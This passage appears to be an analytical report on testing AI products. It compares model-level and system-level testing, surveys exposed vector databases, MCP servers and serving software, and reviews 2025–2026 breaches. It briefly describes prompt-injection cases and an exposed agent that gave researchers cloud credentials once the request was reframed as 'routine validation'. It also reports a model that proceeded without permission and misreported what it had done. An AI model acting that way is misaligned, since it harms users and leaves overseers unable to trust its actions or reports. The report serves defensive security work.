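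### How many products have published tests?

Few developers appear to publish safety test results for their agents as deployed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Many of these agents run on models that do have system cards, so a buyer can easily mistake the model's results for the product's.

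The index measures disclosure rather than testing, and it describes agents as of the end of 2025, a long time ago for such products.

Some newer tests come closer to covering a whole product. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 in the software of its work assistant, Claude Cowork, and ran attacks through web pages in 110 test environments, ten times each. Twenty-nine of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with the product's injection filters off, and none succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so a determined attacker working on the current product might do better. In late September, OpenAI added a system card appendix about "dots", its always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

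In other parts of the same reports, Anthropic mostly tests the model itself, rather than the company's apps, for misaligned behaviour such as deception or escaping a sandbox. Anthropic also says its automated audit has limited coverage of multi-agent systems and very long tasks. Customers increasingly use agents for both.

Google's public summary for its Gemini 4 Argon model gives even less detail. Red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A separate 217-page safety report has many more results, but he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

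### Should testers concentrate on the model or the system?

Microsoft's red team makes the practical case for testing whole systems in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., January 2025). They argue that testers should start from what a product can do and where people use it, because attackers look for the easiest way in, whether or not it involves the model. In one of their cases, an AI product that processed videos relied on an outdated component with an ordinary security flaw, which no set of prompts for the model would have revealed. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, since a fixed benchmark can't include harms that nobody has thought of yet.

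The paper draws on broad experience, but all of it comes from one company's work and the cases are illustrations, so it can't show how often the weak point is the surrounding system rather than the model.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta make the more theoretical argument in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI developers have narrowed red teaming to a search for flaws in models. Red teaming began as a way for military planners to challenge their own assumptions. Some failures appear only when models, users and other systems interact, so the paper recommends testing the whole system, from the first design decisions to retirement, as well as the model.

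Google DeepMind wrote in May 2025 that resisting indirect prompt injection would need defences at every layer, down to the hardware that serves the model, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes several defences outside the model in Google's own product, including fixed rules on which links an agent may open and a separate agent that checks proposed actions. A business that rents only the model would have to build and test its own equivalents.

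The case for model-level tests is that they do things system-level tests can't. A developer can run the same prompts on every new version to see whether it has become weaker, as OpenAI did before it adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra. Buyers can compare models before they build anything. An improvement to a model also reaches every product that uses it, so thousands of companies could benefit without hiring a tester. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

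Model tests can also stop a bad release. According to Mint, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found that the model sometimes continued without asking permission or misreported what it had done. That decision protected every customer who would have used the model, while a system test at the online shop could at best have protected that shop.

The claim that results are comparable is the weaker part of this reply. Anthropic tested its models on Gray Swan's benchmark without its injection-specific safeguards, but understands that rival models may have been tested with theirs on. It also leaves out older models that competitors in Gray Swan's contests had attacked directly, because attacks designed for a model make it look worse. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once nearly all of them score near the top. OpenAI has retired two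 of its own injection tests, one of them for connectors, because recent models pass nearly all the cases. Connectors may still be a weak point in a customer's product, even if the model passes that test.

Model tests are better than product tests for choosing which model to rent and for checking whether an update has made it worse. They can't replace a test of the product when deciding whether it is safe to launch, because the most serious flaws may be in code the model's developer has never seen. If the shop can afford only one kind of test, it should test its own system, since the developer already tests the model and nobody else will test the shop's documents and tools.

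### Models that no provider tests for the deployer

That division of work no longer applies if the shop downloads a model and runs it on its own servers. The original developer may have published good test results, but the download contains only the weights, not the filters and monitoring that a developer runs around a hosted model. The shop has to add its own safeguards and test them together with the model.

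Fine-tuned models need new tests even if the original model did well. Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (2023) that further training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. The models they studied are now several generations old, so the effect may be smaller today. But refusals still depend on training. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training ran simulated influence campaigns and scored up to 29.5 out of 32, while fully trained versions refused the task.

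The simplest check is to send the same harmful requests and injection attempts to the model before and after fine-tuning, with enough prompts to detect a change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. With 100 prompts, the weakened model has a 13% chance of showing no failures (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and the original has about a 39% chance of showing at least one. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number of failures is about five before fine-tuning and 20 after, a difference that is hard to miss.

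A model that a company trains from scratch has no test results from outside the company. Many such models are small and do one job, such as sorting support tickets or spotting fraud, and may never appear on a list of the company's AI products. The people who trained a model are often the only ones who know how it works, and they will usually have measured its accuracy. But they may never check whether it has memorised customer data or who can copy its weights from the server unless someone asks them to.

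## Who tests the data stores, integrations and serving software?

Outside researchers test the products that many companies build into their AI systems, such as vector databases and model servers. Only the company running such a product can fully test its own configuration, and there is almost no published data on how many companies do. The available measurements are mostly counts of companies that made the simplest configuration mistake, leaving a product open to the internet. In 2025, about a third of the internet-facing instances of Chroma, a popular vector database, returned data to strangers. In 2026, about 40% of the remote MCP servers in one large study offered their tools without requiring a login.

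### Data stores

Bounty researchers usually reach a company's stored conversations through the application in front of them. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 1* (2026) lists flaws from AI programmes on the company's bounty platform:

- By changing an identifier in a request, a user could have read other people's chat sessions, perhaps including personal data and uploaded documents.
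- In products that several companies share, a user could have changed a parameter and seen another company's data.
- Features that import documents, such as one that summarises a web page, could reach internal services that outsiders can't.
- Error messages and debugging pages revealed service credentials.

The first is the conversation-number flaw from the online shop's assistant. All four put data at risk, but the fixes belong in the application or infrastructure. YesWeHack doesn't say how often its researchers found each flaw. YesWeHack's earlier article, *Mitigating AI cybersecurity risks with Bug Bounty Programs* (2025), says that conventional flaws account for most valid reports about AI products. This fits Cobalt's results for 2024, when SQL injection was the most common finding.

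The 2025 article also notes that a company may exclude third-party components from its programme because only their vendor can repair them. If the shop rented its vector database, that rule would exclude the database's software. A researcher might reasonably assume that it also excluded the shop's own settings, which the vendor can't repair.

A vector database can also leak data directly, rather than through the application. Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, points out that these databases store the original text alongside the embeddings, so anyone who copies a database can read the text. Many products ship with authentication switched off because their developers designed them for quick experiments. Orca's researchers found an open database of support tickets, some containing passwords that customers had sent to the support team. The passwords still worked, and the researchers used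 them to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms.

UpGuard (2025) gives counts, which Orca does not. In April 2025, the company found 1,170 Chroma databases on the internet and asked each for its collections, which are named groups of documents. It got data from 406 (35%). Most of these held little of interest, and only 32% had five or more collections. One contained customer support chat logs, which the owner had apparently added to help a chatbot answer common questions.

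Strangers could also change the data in an open database. In a demonstration on its own database, UpGuard deleted correct documents, added misleading ones and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's website. Similar changes to the shop's database would have the same effect as the poisoned supplier manual, and the attacker wouldn't need access to the supplier portal.

In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, reported a later count of about 2,500 exposed Chroma servers, found between September and mid-December 2025. The most common version dated from January of that year, so many owners had probably installed the software once and never updated it. The team had a language model sort a sample of the documents by subject, and it labelled some as personal or corporate data and a few dozen as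 prompt injection attacks. No human checked the labels, and the researchers advise readers to take the results with "a large pinch of salt". Attackers may have planted the prompt injections, or somebody may have been collecting examples.

Switching on authentication doesn't stop every attack. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw that let attackers run code on a Chroma server without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026). The attack works before the server finishes checking the login, and about 73% of exposed servers ran a vulnerable version, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-45829*. Keeping the database off the public internet protects it better than a password alone. Milvus, another vector database, also had a flaw that gave access without a login. Wiz credits one researcher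 with discovering it and notes independent reports from two others. Outsiders therefore do examine these products, or at least the popular open-source ones.

None of these scans covers retrieval permissions. Suppose the shop builds a second assistant for its staff and copies the text of the company wiki into a vector database, including a page on salaries that only managers may open. Unless somebody also wrote code to copy the access rule and apply it to every search, a warehouse worker who asks about pay will get passages from that page. This would happen even if the database were up to date, password-protected and unreachable from the internet.

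Even if the vector database has a copy of the wiki page's access rule, it may keep the old rule until the next import after the shop withdraws a manager's access. A proper test therefore needs two accounts, a document that only one of them may read, and a second search after the shop withdraws that account's access. An outside researcher has no staff accounts, so the shop has to run this test itself or hire someone.

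### Integrations

A tool usually logs in to other systems with a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. If the account has broad rights, the shop's assistant could show a customer someone else's order without any part of the system breaking down:

1. A logged-in customer asks about order 5512, which belongs to a stranger.
2. The model produces a tool call for order 5512.
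3. The tool logs in to the customer database with its service account, which can read every record because the tool has to serve every customer.
4. The database checks that the service account may read the record and returns it.
5. The model puts the stranger's name and address in its reply.

The database can't block the request, because nothing in the request identifies the customer who asked. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. The shop can prevent it by having the tool check that the customer owns the records, or by giving the tool a temporary token that opens only that customer's records.

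An MCP server may not even check that the caller is a customer. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that accept requests from anyone and pass them on using a stored password or access token. One returned a named person's retirement balance to Wiz's researchers, who had not logged in. Another gave callers access to an AI agent that could run commands, with no access control except the model's own refusals. The agent refused a direct request for the server's cloud credentials but gave them to the researchers when they described the same action as routine validation.

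The owner of such a server may not notice an attack. The system behind the server receives a normal request from its usual account, so it records no failed login and raises no alarm.

Several teams have measured how common open MCP servers are. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* gives a 2025 baseline from the security company Knostic. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each an MCP greeting to confirm that it was an MCP server. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers and found one false positive. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, read the servers' lists of tools but never ran any of the tools. Padilla (2026) went furthest in *Exposed by Design*, sending test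 attacks to live servers.

| Study | Date | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 found, 119 checked by hand | All 119 listed their tools without authentication |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 services | 1,056 offered direct database queries, 687 offered control of a system |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 confirmed, 414 tested | 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth; 68 reportable flaws |
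| Wiz | 2026 | Number not given | About 70% listed all their tools to strangers, 42% returned real data, 10% exposed a sensitive system |

The 40.55% and 91.8% figures differ partly because the first counts servers with no authentication, while the second counts servers without OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to an account. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, as 29% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study did. Adding those to the servers with no authentication gives about 70% without OAuth. The rest of the difference may come from Padilla's selection, since servers that strangers can use are easier to test.

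Leaving a server open isn't always a flaw, since some servers provide only public information, such as the weather. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Some exposed servers may be decoys. Censys suspects this of a group named "prod-corp-mcp-server", which displayed what looked like a large company's access keys.

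Wiz's 10% is therefore a better guide to the danger than the 70%. Wiz also reports that 80% of cloud environments contain MCP and that about one in six of those expose a server, or roughly 13% of all environments. Its researchers didn't try any tools that write or delete data, to avoid doing damage, so they couldn't confirm that those tools worked.

Padilla found about one reportable flaw for every six servers tested. The evidence for some of these flaws is indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request aimed at Amazon's internal credential service, instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but doesn't prove that an attacker would get any credentials. Wiz did obtain temporary credentials this way on a few servers. Padilla also counts 687 tools that can run commands without access controls. Three months earlier, Censys had counted the same number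 of services offering system control, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. Many may also have been experiments their owners switched off. Either way, a yearly penetration test will miss most servers that exist for only a few days.

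Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that do use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common kind, present in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic registration, which lets a new client program sign itself up without human approval. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

The 119 servers tested are a small and probably unusual part of the 2,428 with OAuth. The team kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates and any it couldn't test. It dropped 316 because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. Those may well be the best-protected servers in the sample, so the result doesn't mean every OAuth server is flawed.

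The studies also differ on which version of MCP the exposed servers use. Wiz reports that nearly all use the original version, which had no authentication, whereas Censys found the March 2025 version on 89.4%. A likely explanation is that a server supporting several versions accepts the one the client proposes when they connect, so each result may reflect the version that the company's own scanner proposed. Even the newer version makes authentication optional.

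Companies can buy scanners that check MCP servers automatically, but the results are unreliable. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers from public code and prepared more than 37,000 of them for live testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, and different scanners often disagreed. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

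### Serving software and hardware

If the shop ran its own model, it might use Ollama, a popular free program. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so users have to put a server that checks logins in front of it. In late 2025, Girnus and colleagues confirmed that more than 113,000 Ollama servers answered basic queries from the internet. Strangers can use these models at the owner's expense. On many servers, they can also replace the model or rewrite its system prompt, so an attacker could change the shop's returns policy without touching the shop's code.

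Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes the security company Intruder's 2026 scan of about a million exposed services. Intruder found them by searching for web addresses that begin with words like "ai" or "llm". Marr concludes that this software was more exposed and misconfigured on average than any other Intruder had investigated, but the rate varied greatly between products.

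| Product | Use | Exposed | Open without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | More than 5,200 | 1,652 (about 31%) |
| Langflow | Builds AI workflows | More than 300 | 25 (about 8%) |
| Flowise | Builds AI workflows | More than 2,650 | 92 (about 3%) |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | More than 12,000 | 24 (0.2%) |

Default settings probably explain much of the variation. Marr read the source code of several products and found that a fresh installation often had no login. The sample also leaves out servers without a descriptive name, so it contains few of the Ollama servers that TrendAI found. People who give a server a descriptive name may also configure it more carefully.

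Censys (2026) found that more than 294,000 internet addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools in July 2026, up from about 183,000 the previous October. Underhill (2026) reported in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* that exposures of Langflow grew by 169% and those of LiteLLM by 97%. LiteLLM passes requests to models from several developers and may hold an access key for each, so one break-in can expose all the keys.

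Software that manages hardware can have similar problems. AMD fixed a critical flaw in a program that monitors its AI chips. The program accepted connections from any network address, so an attacker could remotely change the chips' configuration and perhaps disable them.

Girnus and colleagues provide the broadest count of known flaws. They searched 330,239 CVEs for AI-related keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,086 from 2018 to 2025.

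| Category | CVEs | Share | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | 18% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | 32.9% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | 45.1% |
| AI model security, including serving software | 876 | 14.4% | 40.3% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | 27% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | 46.5% |
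| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% | 38.2% |

The shares add up to about 135% because one CVE can belong to several categories. GPUs are the graphics chips that run most AI models. The hardware category looks the least severe, possibly because its flaws lack severity scores more often. Of all the CVEs, 46% have no score, and the percentages in the last column seem to count those as not severe.

### Why CVE counts partly measure attention

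Like the number of findings in a penetration test, a product's CVE count depends partly on how hard people have looked.

AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's audit of its own machine-learning framework, TensorFlow. The rise presumably reflects closer inspection more than worse code, so a company that chose a framework for its low CVE count would have avoided the one that had just been inspected most thoroughly.

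The same problem affects the low counts. CVEs for data pipelines fell by 11.4% in 2025, while every other category grew. Data pipelines may have become safer, or researchers may have moved on to agents and MCP, which were attracting much more interest. TrendAI's researchers also suspect that Western databases underrepresent Chinese AI products. The Chinese company Tencent accounts for eight of the 35 AI flaws reported through TrendAI's bounty programme.

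The counts also depend on how each category is defined. The hardware category includes NVIDIA's drivers, which also run on gaming computers, so many of its CVEs would exist without AI. MCP flaws are hard to search for because other products use the same three letters. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and could confirm only 24 as flaws in MCP software by February 2026. TrendAI counts 102, of which 95 are from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must be from 2023 or earlier, before MCP existed.

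CVEs also mainly cover software that a vendor distributes. If the shop's import script drops the access rules from its documents, that mistake usually won't get a CVE, however serious it is, although Zhou and colleagues did obtain one for the open customer database. The table therefore can't show that hardware is the weakest part of AI systems, or that companies have secured their data stores.

Girnus and colleagues go further and argue that the recent growth in CVEs for LLM tools shows that attackers are targeting AI systems as they go into production. Attackers rarely report the flaws they find, so the growth is better evidence of what researchers and vendors have been examining.

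### Who looks for flaws in the software

Contests direct some of this attention. At Pwn2Own, run by TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, contestants win money for working attacks on products from a list. In 2025, the Berlin contest had an AI category for the first time, with NVIDIA's Triton model server among the targets. Contestants found a critical flaw in the database Redis and another in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to GPUs.

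Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 attempted ten of the 13 possible AI targets, according to TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

| Category | Products that contestants attempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI databases | Chroma, Oracle Autonomous AI Database | A remote attack on Chroma worked; the one on Oracle failed |
| Coding agents | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor | Contestants found flaws in all three |
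| Local inference | LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama | Flaws in at least LM Studio and Ollama |
| NVIDIA software | Container Toolkit, Megatron Bridge | Flaws in both |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) lists a third database target, pgvector, which nobody attempted. The lack of attempts is not evidence that pgvector is safe, because contestants choose targets partly for convenience. TrendAI notes that a frequently updated product like Ollama is unattractive because an update can ruin weeks of work. None of the ten products was an MCP server.

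Attacks on the coding agents had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository. This resembles how an outsider could attack a real user, and it tests the product together with its tools rather than the model alone. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the whole contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, but those figures include browsers, operating systems and other products unrelated to AI.

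Open-source machine-learning software has lost one of its main sources of paid testing. The bounty platform Huntr stopped accepting reports about such software on 30 June 2026. Huntr had ranked among the ten largest contributors to the US National Vulnerability Database since 2022, according to *Adam Nygate*, a profile of Huntr's founder by Palo Alto Networks, which now owns the platform. Huntr said it would keep private any report it hadn't processed by 31 July and pay nothing for it.

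Huntr now runs competitions in which people attack AI agents in environments that it controls, partly because volunteers who maintain open-source projects had to spend too much time assessing reports. The closure of curl's bounty programme also showed this problem. Huntr still accepts reports about model file formats, where a malicious file may run code on the computer that loads it, but the change moves paid testing away from the infrastructure layer and towards agents. So if the number of CVEs for machine-learning frameworks falls in the second half of 2026, the frameworks won't necessarily have become safer.

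NVIDIA pays for some vulnerability reports through a public bounty programme, which covers only the Container Toolkit and the CUDA Toolkit, which programmers use to write software for GPUs. Rewards range from $150 to $15,000. In 2025, NVIDIA was also planning private bounty programmes and an unpaid disclosure programme for everything it makes, according to *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025). A researcher without an invitation to a private programme can therefore report a flaw in the Triton server, but probably won't be paid for it.

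AMD pays bug bounties of $500 to $30,000, with a limit of $10,000 for software, according to TechRadar's *AMD launches bug bounty program with some seriously big rewards*. One of Intel's several tiers pays $250 to $5,000. These sums are below the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a biology jailbreak.

A program can request GPU access through its own configuration labels. NVIDIA considers the operator responsible for deciding which programs may set those labels, so it excludes and closes reports that treat this as NVIDIA's responsibility. That division of work is fair, but it means that neither NVIDIA nor its bounty researchers will test whether a particular company has made that decision well.

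### Known flaws and a company's own settings

Most companies that check these layers probably start with a scanner. It lists the software on their machines, compares the versions with a database of known flaws, and reports the matches. Scanning is cheap and useful, but it only finds flaws that somebody has already discovered.

*2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, summarises Orca Security's scans of more than 1,200 organisations' cloud accounts in the second quarter of 2026. Among organisations that use AI, 64% had vector databases connected to company data and 56% ran frameworks for building agents. Of those with AI software packages, 81% had at least one package with a known flaw. The scanned organisations use Orca's security platform, so they may be more careful than average.

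The 81% measures outdated software, not successful attacks, and a package can contain a flaw in a function that the company never uses. But delaying updates is now harder to justify, since 50.1% of Orca's alerts concern flaws with a public exploit (ready-made attack code), up from 0.2% in its 2024 report.

Woo reports that 99.9% of the alerts with an available fix remain unpatched, but this may be a poor measure of how quickly companies install fixes. If an alert disappears once the company updates the package, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched, however fast companies act. The time between a fix's release and its installation would be a better measure.

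Orca's scans also check some settings. Of the organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, 80% had kept all five of the defaults that Orca considers insecure, including direct internet access. 29.5% of AI users had stored at least one AI access key in an unsafe place. These checks go further than a list of outdated packages, but they only compare settings with general rules. A scanner can detect whether a database requires a password, but not whether a salary page meant only for managers is open to other staff.

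The shop would need several kinds of check to find these four problems:

| Problem | Scan for known flaws | Scan from the internet | Test with two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector database runs a version with a published flaw | Finds it | Finds it only if the database is exposed | Misses it |
| The vector database is open to anyone | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| The staff assistant shows the salary page to a warehouse worker | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
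| The customer-record tool opens a stranger's order | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The first two checks are easy to automate, and vendors sell both. The third requires knowing who should be allowed to see what, which no outside company can work out from the software. Once the shop has written those rules down, the test is quick. The shop can run the scans every night and repeat the two-account test whenever it changes its import script, tools or access rules.

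## Do incidents arise in the layers that go untested?

Many incidents probably do arise in untested layers, but the evidence is indirect. In six of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, the first failure was in an ordinary component outside the model, such as a login, a database or a cloud credential. A tester confined to the chat page would have missed all six. In most of these cases, though, it is unknown whether anyone had tested that component before the incident. In the clearest exception, the company had annual penetration tests, which missed the flaw.

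The table places each case by the layer that failed first, which isn't always the layer where the harm occurred.

| Case | Kind | What failed first | Layer | Earlier testing of that part | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Researchers' report | Log database open to the internet | Data | Unknown | Internet scan of every port |
| McHire, June 2025 | Researchers' report | Default password, then a missing ownership check | Application | Penetration tests that missed it | Review of old accounts, test with two accounts |
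| Salesloft Drift, March–August 2025 | Attack | Access to a GitHub account | Infrastructure | Unknown | Red team that includes developers' accounts |
| McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026 | Researchers' report | Interfaces without a login, then SQL injection | Application | Open to outside researchers, otherwise unknown | Web penetration test |
| Railway, October 2026 | Attack | New flaw in the build system | Infrastructure | Unknown | Test that starts from a stolen internal credential |
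| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Attack | Internal credentials, then a breached supplier | Infrastructure | Unknown | The same, but only Fireworks could run it |

DeepSeek's case could also count as infrastructure, because the fault lay in how somebody had configured the database server.

None of the six cases began with a flaw specific to AI, but a different selection would change that. In 2025, for example, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Woo cites it as evidence that anyone who can submit text an agent may later read is a potential attacker. To catch it, testers would have to plant text for the agent to read, as with the shop's poisoned manual.

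### Flaws that researchers reported

Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek within minutes of starting to check the company's external defences. Wiz's researchers mapped about 30 internet addresses, most of which looked harmless. The database answered on two unusual ports, so a scan limited to the standard web ports would have missed it. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text, and anyone could have run commands on it without logging in. DeepSeek promptly closed public access to it.

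The same mistake was still happening in October 2026. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an open storage account at 302.ai, a company that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. The files included 144,000 chat logs, some from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. The online shop could therefore lose its customers' conversations through such an intermediary, even if its own database were secure.

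McHire, made by Paradox, is a recruitment chatbot that most McDonald's franchisees use. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they first tried prompt injection, which failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies. They then found a staff login page and got in with "123456" as both username and password. Once logged in, they requested an applicant's record by number, and lowering the number by one brought up a stranger's contact details. This is the same flaw as the one with conversation numbers in the shop's assistant.

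Carroll and Curry's own application was numbered about 64 million, so they concluded that the flaw exposed the personal data of that many applicants. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that most of the chat records contained no personal information. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did contain personal information. Seven records are too few to settle the question, but both sides agree that a stranger could have read all the chat records.

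McHire is the most useful of the six cases because something is known about its earlier testing. Paradox admitted that none of its penetration tests had identified the issue. Krebs on Security (2025) adds that the company passed two well-known security audits in 2019, the year the account with the weak password was last used. Paradox doesn't specify whether its testers had access to the staff interface, so the interface was either a neglected component of a tested product or a poorly tested one. A survey would have recorded the application layer as tested in both cases.

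The researchers also couldn't find a public address for reporting flaws, so they emailed whomever they could. Paradox later promised a security contact and a bug bounty programme.

In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 interfaces that required no login and then used SQL injection to gain full control of the live database. It reached 46.5 million chat messages in less than two hours. According to AI Directory, the database also held 95 system prompts, and McKinsey said it found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

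Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) notes that the system prompts were writable. Although the type of flaw was decades old, its possible effect was specific to AI, because an attacker could have changed how the assistant answered tens of thousands of consultants without sending it a hostile prompt.

Digital Health Insights later added that a vulnerability programme had invited the attack, so this case also shows outside testing working as intended. It is unknown whether McKinsey's own testers had examined the interfaces. The Stack reports CodeWall's claim that standard tools would not have flagged the SQL injection. CodeWall has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for automated scanners. It doesn't explain the missing login checks, which an ordinary web test should have found.

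### What attackers used

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. The Record reports that an attacker had access to a GitHub account belonging to Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud account and stole the tokens that let Drift log in to its customers' other systems. CyberScoop's article on Salesloft's investigation does not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

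According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker then exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

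Any of those customers could have checked what Drift's token allowed, whereas a month of testing Drift's chat window for prompt injection could have found nothing relevant. If the shop used such a product and limited its access to open support tickets, a thief with the token would get the tickets but not the whole customer database.

The attack on Railway, which hosts other companies' applications, went through several internal systems. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* gives the sequence:

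1. The attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build system and took a credential meant for routine tasks.
2. Another internal system accepted that credential as trusted, which exposed a copy of Railway's source code.
3. In the code, the attacker found a wrongly configured identity in the system that deploys new software.
4. This led to a machine that could decrypt customers' stored secrets.

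A scan for known flaws could not have found the first step of the attack. But testers who assumed that someone had already stolen a build credential, and checked how far they could get with it, might well have found the other three. The attacker reached the secrets of up to 100,000 workspaces, picked out those that looked like keys for AI models, and ran up about $740,000 in usage.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in the same month. In the first, someone used internal credentials to read secrets stored with customers' evaluation jobs, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The second began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

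The second breach spread to companies whose own systems did not have the flaw that caused it. The stolen data included chat transcripts from the workspace app Notion. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes this as "not a breach of our systems". That is true of its servers, but the conversations belonged to its users. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data. The attacker also started with an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks and eventually published a malicious extension.

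Notion had no right to attack Fireworks' machines in a penetration test, so it depended on Fireworks and its suppliers to test them. Notion could still decide which transcripts to send and how long Fireworks should keep them.

The known facts about the Fireworks breaches also changed over several weeks. After the first breach, the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed models or training data. A later investigation found that the attackers had reached datasets and partly built models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. The data that Fireworks first reported to Notion as stolen turned out to be artificial test data, and Fireworks did not warn until four days later that the attackers might have reached customers' data too. Sorting these incidents by layer in the first week would have missed some of the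 damage.

Railway and Fireworks were part of a larger wave of incidents. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and the list has since grown to 15. According to Infobae, Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and couldn't attribute them to a single group, so they aren't all examples of one neglected weakness.

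### What breached organisations report

Surveys cover more incidents in less detail. A study sponsored by IBM (2026) covered 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM (2025). The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations that affected AI (27%). These causes belong mainly to the application and infrastructure layers, as did those in the six cases above.

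Every organisation in the sample had suffered some breach, so the 20% does not measure the risk for an ordinary company. The percentages for causes are also based on small numbers. If the 27% is a share of the organisations with an AI breach, it represents roughly 33 of them.

Testing the model still matters because the two most expensive types of AI incident in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) were attacks on the model. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A few very expensive cases could have raised these averages. A company that tested only its plug-ins and cloud settings would miss both attacks.

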